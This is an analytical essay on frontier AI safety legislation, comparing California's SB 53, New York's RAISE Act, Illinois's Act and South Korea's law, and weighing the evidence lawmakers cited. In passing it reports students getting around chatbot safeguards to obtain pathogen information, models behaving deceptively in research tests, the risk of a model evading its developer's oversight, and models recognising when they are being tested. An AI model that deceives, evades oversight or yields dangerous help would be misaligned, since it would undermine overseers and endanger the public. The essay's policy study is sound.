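SB 53 was a modest bill when Wiener introduced it in January 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill, and reports that some safety advocates were disappointed that it included no reporting or auditing duties. Many people were waiting to see what the working group would recommend. The Senate passed this version 37 to 0 on 28 May.

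The group published its final report on 17 June. Three weeks later, Wiener announced amendments that turned SB 53 into a frontier safety bill. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, described the amendments as putting the report's recommendations into law. The senators cast their 37–0 vote before the amendments added the bill's main duties, so it is a poor measure of support for the final law. When the expanded bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators voted against it.

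The report did not endorse any bill. It argued for "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risk so that outsiders can check. The bill's sponsors, in a letter reproduced in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), traced SB 53's main parts to four of the report's recommendations:

- disclosure of risks and of the measures taken against them;
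- disclosure of tests carried out before release;
- a reporting system for incidents, compulsory for developers and voluntary for the public;
- whistleblower protection that covers dangerous conduct even when it breaks no existing law.

The sponsors' reading of the report was fair, but the bill's opponents also cited it. The working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size because a small company could build an influential and risky model, and it gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations quoted this passage to argue against SB 53's revenue test.

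### How SB 53 works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a company as a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model above the compute threshold. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must first write and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year, and must publish and justify any significant change within 30 days.

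The Act does not define how much risk is too much. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) explains that developers must disclose "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, but need not meet any particular standard. Developers must also comply with their own frameworks. If a developer promises that outside biologists will test each model before release and then skips the test, the state can fine it. The same conduct might have been legal if the promise had been vaguer.

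Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model or a substantially changed version of an old one. A smaller developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

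Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports. From 2027, the office will publish anonymised information each year about the incidents it has reviewed.

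Employees who work on these risks can take concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and their employer may not retaliate. They are protected if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The protections also cover employees at frontier companies who warn about models below the compute threshold.

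Only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the revenue threshold. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under that clause.

Finally, if the state provides the money, SB 53 sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. CalCompute helped widen the bill's coalition, though it has little to do with preventing catastrophe. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, called it the one part of the bill everyone should agree on.

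### What the bargaining removed

SB 53 reached its final form on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted. The amendments were large enough that the bill went back to Bauer-Kahan's committee, whose staff listed what had been removed from it since July.

| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | SB 53 before the late amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or cost test | Over $100 million in computing costs | Over $100 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue for the full duties |
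| Power to stop a release | Ban on models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Updates to coverage | State agency, with the new board's approval | Attorney general | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

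Losing audits matters because most of SB 53 depends on what companies write about themselves. An auditor could have checked whether a developer followed its framework. Without one, the state has to rely on whistleblowers, reported incidents and whatever outsiders can infer from published documents. The amendments also weakened whistleblower protections by excluding contractors, and the committee's staff pointed out that this leaves outside testers unprotected.

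The definition of an incident also narrowed. SB 1047 had covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt, through, for example, the theft of model weights or a model acting on its own without a user's request. In July 2025, SB 53 still counted the theft of sensitive technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). The September amendments limited most categories to events that had already hurt someone, so the theft of a frontier model's weights no longer counted by itself. Lawmakers thus excluded most of the near misses that could have warned them of a disaster, a gap that the events of July 2026 exposed.

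Some amendments added requirements, such as a new one for smaller frontier developers to publish basic information. But most addressed industry complaints, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened the law.

Unlike in 2024, the governor's office helped negotiate the bill's text, which reduced the chance of another veto. Wiener told the committee on 11 September that he had worked intensively with "stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

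### Who was for it and who was against

Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, which in California means they promoted the bill alongside its author. Their allies included trade unions, children's advocates and the University of California, as well as AI safety organizations such as the Future of Life Institute. Many of these groups had not previously focused on catastrophic AI risk. Encode's witness compared AI with social media, which lawmakers had left largely unregulated until its harms were widespread.

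Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic noted that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published similar safety policies, and argued that a legal duty would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning theirs. The argument is reasonable, but it also shows that the law required little of the companies that already had these policies.

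The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it further. They argued that a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have 60 days to fix a violation. They also warned that hackers or foreign governments might get hold of the confidential risk summaries.

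The largest companies mostly stayed out of the public argument in Sacramento. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice-chair, asked why the big platforms had taken no position, and Wiener said he could not speak for them. OpenAI had written to Newsom to argue that developers should have to comply only with federal standards, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. After the signing, Meta called the law "a positive step".

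Dixon also asked what worst case the bill was meant to prevent. Wiener described the possibility of AI helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and of attacks on the banking system or the electric grid. The only harm he said had already happened was chatbots encouraging children to kill themselves, and he conceded that this might fall outside the bill's definitions.

His other argument for passing a light law early was aimed at legislators who worried about innovation. He told Dixon that if the state did nothing and "something goes badly awry", the public reaction could lead to much harsher rules.

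### Why Newsom signed the second bill

The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was much weaker. It had no power to block a release, no auditors, no new regulator and far smaller fines, so Newsom could sign it at less risk to an industry he regularly praised. One of his main objections to SB 1047 supports this explanation, because SB 53 did not resolve it. In 2024 he had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 kept the same compute threshold and reserved most duties for companies with high revenue, which excluded even more developers. SB 53 provided for yearly advice on updating the definitions, but SB 1047 had gone further and let a state agency update the compute threshold itself. Either the objection had never been decisive, or it mattered less once crossing the threshold led mostly to paperwork.

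The bill's weakness doesn't fully explain its history, though. The version that the Senate passed unanimously in May would have been easier to sign than the final one. Wiener made the bill considerably stronger in July, then partly reversed those changes in September. He would not have needed to strengthen it if he had only wanted the least demanding bill that could pass.

The report came out between May and July and gave Wiener a list of duties that experts chosen by the governor had recommended. It also made a second veto awkward, since Newsom could hardly complain again that the bill lacked an expert basis. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom called the report "a roadmap to regulate frontier AI prudently and proactively". The group's three leaders also supported the law, writing that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report, in a statement included in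 the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

It is less clear whether the report's evidence changed Newsom's mind. His signing message doesn't mention any particular finding about what models can do. He had also chosen the group's leaders, including a known critic of SB 1047, and may have expected them to recommend something moderate. The report didn't save the audit requirement either, which the negotiators dropped even though the committee's staff had noted that it fitted the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The report's influence explains why the bill required disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and why these duties appeared when they did, but not why they ended up so weak.

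Federal policy had also changed since the veto. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which was preparing guidance on national security risks. By September 2025 Trump had revoked the Biden order, and Newsom's office said SB 53 was needed partly because the federal government had failed to pass a comprehensive AI policy. But Congress hadn't passed one in 2024 either, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Federal inaction gave him a justification for signing SB 53, and the retreat from Biden's policy probably strengthened it, but neither explains by itself why he signed one bill and vetoed the other.

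The industry's milder response is also hard to treat as a separate cause, since it was largely due to the bill containing less that companies opposed. Anthropic's letter makes clear that the company preferred SB 53 because it replaced mandates with disclosure. The trade associations thanked Wiener for his amendments while still opposing the bill.

With only two bills to compare, nobody can measure how much each factor contributed. Most plausibly, the report made it possible to add safety duties to a whistleblower bill, and the concessions made those duties acceptable to Newsom. If Wiener had brought SB 1047 back unchanged, even with the report to support it, Newsom would probably have vetoed it again, since the group had not recommended a ban on risky releases or a new regulator.

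The lack of a disaster shaped this bargain. In 2024, Newsom could veto a bill that both chambers had passed and spend a year on a replacement without having to explain the delay to victims or their families. Supporters had no disaster they could use to pressure him, so they needed his consent. They got it by asking developers for little more than the leading ones had already promised.

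## How did similar laws pass in New York, Illinois and South Korea?

California's compromise soon became a draft for other states. Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy from one government to another. The first law of its kind is hard to write because legislators have to define a frontier model, guess how companies will react and convince colleagues that the duties are workable. Once one state has done this and the companies have accepted the result, the next can copy the text. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California loses little if New York requires the same document. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal is ready and the politics are easier, so a legislature should need less of a crisis to act.

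If this account is right, later laws should reuse the wording of earlier ones and pass faster, with less resistance. New York is a good test because its legislature passed one bill before California enacted its frontier AI law and another bill afterwards.

### New York's first attempt

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025, when SB 53 was still a whistleblower bill. The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, had no American frontier law to copy, but their text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), closely resembles SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of computing to train, and it gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also prohibited them from deploying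 a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban covered a company's own use of a model as well as its release, but not training, development or testing.

"Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

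An earlier draft from the New York State Senate required yearly independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions before the June vote. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists them among the changes in the later rewrite, but the bill that passed in June already lacked both.

The sponsors justified the Act by what might happen if New York waited. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they warned that "the policy window to address severe risks may close soon", and Bores spoke of "seeing around the corner and seizing this narrow window". They seem to have meant the time left before AI systems become too dangerous or too entrenched to regulate, whereas Kingdon's windows open and close with politics. They cited expert forecasts of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss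 of control, but did not name any accident.

A coalition letter against the bill, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, predicted "unworkable burdens on technology developers". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have too much freedom to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. This worry was reasonable, since the bill didn't define the term and a first violation could cost a company $10 million. Gounardes and Bores said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had spent millions trying to stop or weaken the bill.

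### The governor's rewrite

Kathy Hochul, the governor of New York, did not act on the bill until December. By then Newsom had signed SB 53. Hochul's opening offer was to replace the whole RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of the California law, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Legislators refused to weaken the bill that much, and the two sides were deadlocked for a time.

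Hochul and legislators settled through a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after legislators agree to change it in their next session. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, about a week after President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In her accompanying memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

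| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53, the governor's starting point | Final RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Limit on deployment | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger |
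| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it clearly raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if someone is hurt | Reportable if someone is hurt |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

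The most important provision New York's bill lost was its ban on deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), which compared the New York and California bills while both awaited signature, put the ban first among their differences. Without it, New York can penalise a company for hiding a risk or breaking its own safety framework, but the Act does not let the state keep a dangerous model off the market.

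The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily before they earn much. The June bill would have imposed all its duties on a start-up that had spent $150 million training a frontier model and earned $50 million a year. Under the final Act, the start-up must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The attorney general can't fine it, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers. City & State New York points out that the original test would have covered more Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue.

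Legislators presented the 72-hour deadline as one of their main victories. It is a fifth of California's 15 days, and it starts once the company has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. But the final Act covers far fewer incidents than the June bill. That bill had included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the failure of important safety controls and unauthorized use of a model, provided that the event clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final text, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reproduces, uses California's narrower list, so companies don't have to report most near misses.

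The new office in the Department of Financial Services may prove to be the more important gain. Developers fund it through fees, and large ones must give it a statement identifying their owners and contact people. It will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. It can also write regulations, which California's Office of Emergency Services largely cannot. Cooley notes that these could include further reporting requirements, so the office might restore some near-miss reporting without another vote in the legislature. The department has long regulated cybersecurity at financial companies.

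A few changes made the Act stricter. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, and developers were required to publish a report with each new model. Legislators also changed two details of California's wording, so that a framework must describe "in detail" how a company "handles" catastrophic risk, rather than how it "approaches" it, as in SB 53. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". It is arguably the strongest on deadlines, repeat fines and regulatory powers, but Davis Polk (2026) notes that it lacks the whistleblower protections in California's law.

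Hochul might have demanded a weaker bill even if SB 53 had never passed, since she had her own objections and had heard from the same industry. But SB 53 gave her a complete alternative that another large state had already adopted, so legislators could no longer ask her to choose between their bill and no law at all. SB 53 thus helped a frontier AI law survive in New York, while also helping Hochul remove much of what the legislature had originally passed.

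New York justified the final Act without a disaster of its own, using reasons copied from California. The Act's findings repeat SB 53's "concern" about advanced AI systems almost word for word.

### Illinois passes a bill in sixteen days

Illinois moved much faster. On 11 May 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment to SB 315, a placeholder bill that had sat idle for more than a year. Her amendment and three later ones turned it into the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it unchanged, 110 to 0, on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The leaders of both parties in the House and the Republican leader in the Senate co-sponsored it.

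Advocates and companies had been discussing the idea for longer than the sixteen days between the Illinois bill's first amendment and its last vote. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that it was open to a coordinated approach by the states. Its representative said that Illinois, New York and California could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI had asked Newsom the year before to let developers follow federal standards alone, but it now supported the Illinois bill, as did Anthropic.

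Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July. He said that Congress and the president should have passed something similar but had been unwilling, "because many are captive to special interests". He presented the law as a choice between guardrails that would benefit both industry and the public and letting a few companies push the costs onto ordinary people. His reasons were more about federal inaction than any particular danger. A governor can also claim credit for leading on regulation without a crisis, and JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes a description of the state as a "national leader in setting guardrails".

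At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said that the world had already seen "the first AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack that used AI against a municipal water utility. He also alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too powerful as a cyberweapon to release to the public. These remarks complicate the claim that Illinois acted without a triggering incident, although he made them nearly six weeks after the House voted.

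The Hugging Face intrusion came five days after Pritzker signed the law, so it could not have influenced either the votes or the signature.

### What the audit adds

From 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's main safety and transparency duties. To keep the auditor honest, the Act bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the company's premises.

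The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any important failures and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to arrange an audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

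The audit fills a gap negotiators left in SB 53. The industry group TechNet objected in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, saw a different problem, which is that a company can pass the audit with a model that is still dangerous. The auditor checks whether the company followed its framework and doesn't decide whether the model should be released.

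Both criticisms have merit because developers write their own frameworks. If a framework promises that two named laboratories will test each model for help with biological weapons, an auditor can easily check whether they did. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor must either make the subjective judgement that TechNet fears or accept almost anything. The audit will therefore probably constrain companies that make specific promises the most, which gives companies a reason to make vaguer ones.

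### How much did Illinois copy?

The Illinois law borrows from both earlier laws, and from a New York provision that never became law.

| Provision in Illinois | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| Definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | California's SB 53, also copied by New York |
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | California's SB 53, also copied by New York |
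| Whistleblower protection | California's SB 53 |
| 72-hour reporting, owner disclosures, fees on developers and higher fines for repeat violations | New York's final RAISE Act |
| Yearly independent audit | New York's early draft of the RAISE Act |
| Federal rules can replace the state's only if they also require audits | New in Illinois |

A yearly audit requirement failed in New York and California before Illinois enacted it. New York's early draft would have made a large developer "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance", starting on a fixed date or 90 days after the company qualified as large, whichever came later. Illinois enacted the same wording and the same 90-day period. In California, SB 1047 had also required a yearly audit, and Wiener put one back into SB 53 before negotiators removed it. This history fits Kingdon's idea of a policy stream,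 in which a rejected proposal can remain available for years.

Illinois was also selective, taking New York's deadline but keeping California's softer wording on frameworks, so companies must describe how they "approach" catastrophic risk. The choices look deliberate and may reflect what each side would accept.

Politicians in both parties acknowledged that Illinois borrowed from other states' laws. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes the law as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Lawmakers argued that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, though only about 20 percent of the population, so their rules would in effect apply nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that developers will offer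 the same models in those states as elsewhere.

The record fits the theory of diffusion in most respects. Later laws reused wording from earlier ones, and the third law passed faster and with less opposition than the first two. The audit requirement in Illinois is harder to explain, because the theory covers copying accepted text, not adding a duty that industry had twice avoided. One plausible reason is that little else was still in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic already had to do most of what the Illinois law required, and they may not have considered the audit alone enough reason to oppose a law that otherwise brought the states' rules closer together.

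But models also became more capable between 2024 and 2026, and Didech's remarks suggest that this had begun to worry legislators. Only two states have followed California, too few to separate the effect of a ready-made text from the effect of growing concern. Levi and colleagues also note that Illinois was only the third state to pass such a law. The other 47 could have copied the same text by then but had not, so a tested text makes a law easier to pass but does not make it likely.

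New York and Illinois also copied SB 53's omissions. All three states now exclude most near misses from incident reporting. This flaw came out of bargaining over SB 53 in California in September 2025, and the other two states adopted it within a year.

### South Korea's duties for high-compute systems

South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it could not have copied the American text. The Act both promotes and regulates the AI industry, and only a small part of it deals with the most powerful systems. Under Article 32, companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of such systems throughout their life. They must also set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry on these measures.

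South Korea's government later set the compute threshold in rules under the Act, using the same number as Biden's executive order and SB 53. Officials may have borrowed it from the United States, but one shared number is much weaker evidence of diffusion than the whole paragraphs New York and Illinois took from California.

The duties for high-compute systems were clearly anticipatory. When the duties took effect, the government still knew of no model they covered, so they could hardly have been a response to harm caused by one. This reasoning does not apply to the whole Act, which also regulates AI products that people in South Korea already use.

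These duties were probably easier to pass because they covered no existing models, so no company faced an immediate cost. By contrast, Wiener had to persuade the governor of California, home to most of the companies that SB 53 would regulate. South Korea's law is good evidence that a legislature can plan for a danger before it exists, but weaker evidence that it can impose costs on powerful companies before anything has gone wrong.

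## What evidence did lawmakers use instead of a disaster?

A legislature that acts before a disaster has to explain why it expects one. For SB 53, the most detailed explanation is an analysis that the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote for the bill's hearing in September 2025. The evidence in it falls into four kinds:

- laboratory tests and demonstrations of what AI systems can do;
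- developers' own findings about the risks of their models;
- public statements by experts;
- comparisons with industries that caused harm in the past.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the staff's summaries suggest.

### Two demonstrations

The analysis describes a 2023 classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the staff, students spent an hour with chatbots, got around their safeguards, and obtained the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice that could help an untrained person misuse them.

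Soice and colleagues (2023) described their work more modestly in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, calling it "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". Students without a scientific background worked with instructors in three groups of three or four. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 and other chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices. No group worked without chatbots, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added to what students could have found by searching. The committee's staff also left out that Soice and colleagues thought the pathogens in question were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released one on purpose, which was part of their reason for publishing.

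The other study, from 2022, concerns chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a company's AI model for finding new drugs and made it favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new structures that it predicted would be more toxic than the known ones. Nobody made or tested any of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect a drug-discovery model, but did not show that any particular molecule was dangerous.

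The researchers wanted policymakers to notice their paper. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) presented it as a "wake-up call" for drug-discovery companies. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team briefed the White House science office, and that team member Filippa Lentzos hoped the work would be "a useful springboard for policy development". Three years later, a California bill analysis mentioned the paper.

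Neither study involved a model that SB 53 would cover. The classroom chatbots fell below the law's compute threshold, and the drug-discovery model wasn't a general-purpose model. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) treats specialised design tools and language models as separate sources of risk, and the 2022 drug-discovery experiment is better evidence about the specialised tools. If anything, the experiment supports Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models.

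The analysis also cites several tests in which models behaved deceptively. All of the tests took place in research settings, and the staff acknowledge that experts disagree considerably about how much danger the results indicate.

### What developers reported about their own models

Some of the committee's evidence comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what they found. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, gives a fuller account of what developers had found about weapons and hacking. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported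 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks.

This was the most direct evidence lawmakers had, since it concerned current frontier models and came from the people with the best access to them. It was also new. Bommasani and colleagues published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June, and wrote that the evidence on weapons and on loss of control had grown between the two versions.

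But "could not rule out" describes the limits of a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release had not ruled out meaningful help to novices. The safeguards were a precaution, and a legislator who reads a company's announcement of them as a finding that a novice could build a weapon with its model has misread it.

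### The Statement on AI Risk

As evidence of expert opinion, the committee's staff quoted the claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" from the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. Several hundred experts had signed it, including pioneers of the field and the heads of major AI companies.

The statement contains no argument and no estimate of probability, so its weight depends entirely on who signed it. When the people building a technology warn that it could kill everyone, a legislator has good reason to ask them why. But the signatures don't show how likely the danger is or when it might arrive, and experts disagreed widely on both. Bommasani and colleagues describe some who thought the most severe risks were decades away and others who thought harm to society as a whole could come within months.

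### The evidence dilemma

The committee's staff did not present this evidence as proof. They quoted the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared for the danger, or it may be too late to act. This is most likely if AI capabilities improve in sudden leaps. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

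Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, and on how burdensome the precaution is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a technical paper on the risks of advanced AI, concedes that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the possible harm is severe. Regulators can learn about car safety from thousands of accidents, but a single engineered pandemic would do too much harm for them to learn about AI the same way.

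This reasoning supports light precautions much more strongly than burdensome ones. If the feared harm never comes, a rule that made five companies publish documents will have wasted some staff time, while a ban on releasing certain models could have deprived the public of major benefits. The evidence lawmakers had in 2025 was probably good enough to justify a publication rule, but it is much less clear that it could have justified a ban.

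### Evidence without observed harm

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, and nobody could point to a past AI catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues responded by arguing that more kinds of information should count as evidence.

In medicine, they note, evidence-based policy often means policy based on randomized trials. They argue that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for that standard, and that policymakers should also use prediction, modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and careful comparison with history. For example, they say we can reliably predict that a nuclear bomb would cause enormous harm without watching one explode.

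The comparison with the nuclear bomb does seem to show that prediction can be evidence. But it doesn't show that the predictions about AI are good, and it makes them look more reliable than they are. Physicists can calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, while no such theory connects a model's score on a biology test to the chance that somebody will use the model to kill people. Bommasani and colleagues say themselves that AI evaluation lacks scientific rigour, which weakens some of the evidence they want policymakers to use.

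### Tobacco, oil and the internet

The historical part of the California report rests mainly on three cases.

The committee's staff used the history of tobacco to justify SB 53's transparency reports. In the 1950s, researchers established a link between smoking and lung cancer, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm, but in public they stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". When the US government first regulated the industry in 1966, it required a single line of warning on each packet. In 1998, the four largest companies settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

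Energy industry scientists knew about climate change when most of its harm still lay in the future. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and forecast a 25 percent increase in its concentration by 2000. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue from this case that modelling can supply sound evidence long before harm is obvious, and that outsiders need access to that evidence.

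They also cite the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of cutting emissions at about 1 percent of world GDP a year and the cost of doing nothing at 5 percent or more. On those figures, cutting emissions would be worth the cost if the damage were at least 20 percent likely (1 ÷ 5) and the cuts prevented all of it. The analysis of SB 53 contains no such estimates for AI.

Policymakers were slow to deal with the internet's security weaknesses, although experts had warned about weak computer security since the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that was supposed to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained, and by the time the internet had become a commercial network they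 were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety has to be built into a technology early. The case also suggests that an incident can't be relied on to bring about reform, because this one was harmful and widely reported, and policymakers still left the underlying problem alone.

The comparisons are better evidence for requiring disclosure than for the danger of AI. Tobacco and oil companies had information that the public needed, and AI developers may too. But all three comparisons involve dangers that turned out to be real. A fairer sample would include technologies whose predicted disasters never came, since legislators don't know which group a new technology belongs to.

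The draft report drew more than 60 comments, and some commenters had a different complaint. They pointed out that AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the motives of those industries, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will keep their promises.

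### What the critics say

Critics have three main complaints about the evidence, one of which is that the tests are contrived. Researchers who set out to make a model misbehave will often succeed, and the result may be a poor guide to ordinary use. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by a civil society project, notes that evaluations before release do not always predict how a model behaves in the real world. This mismatch can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability.

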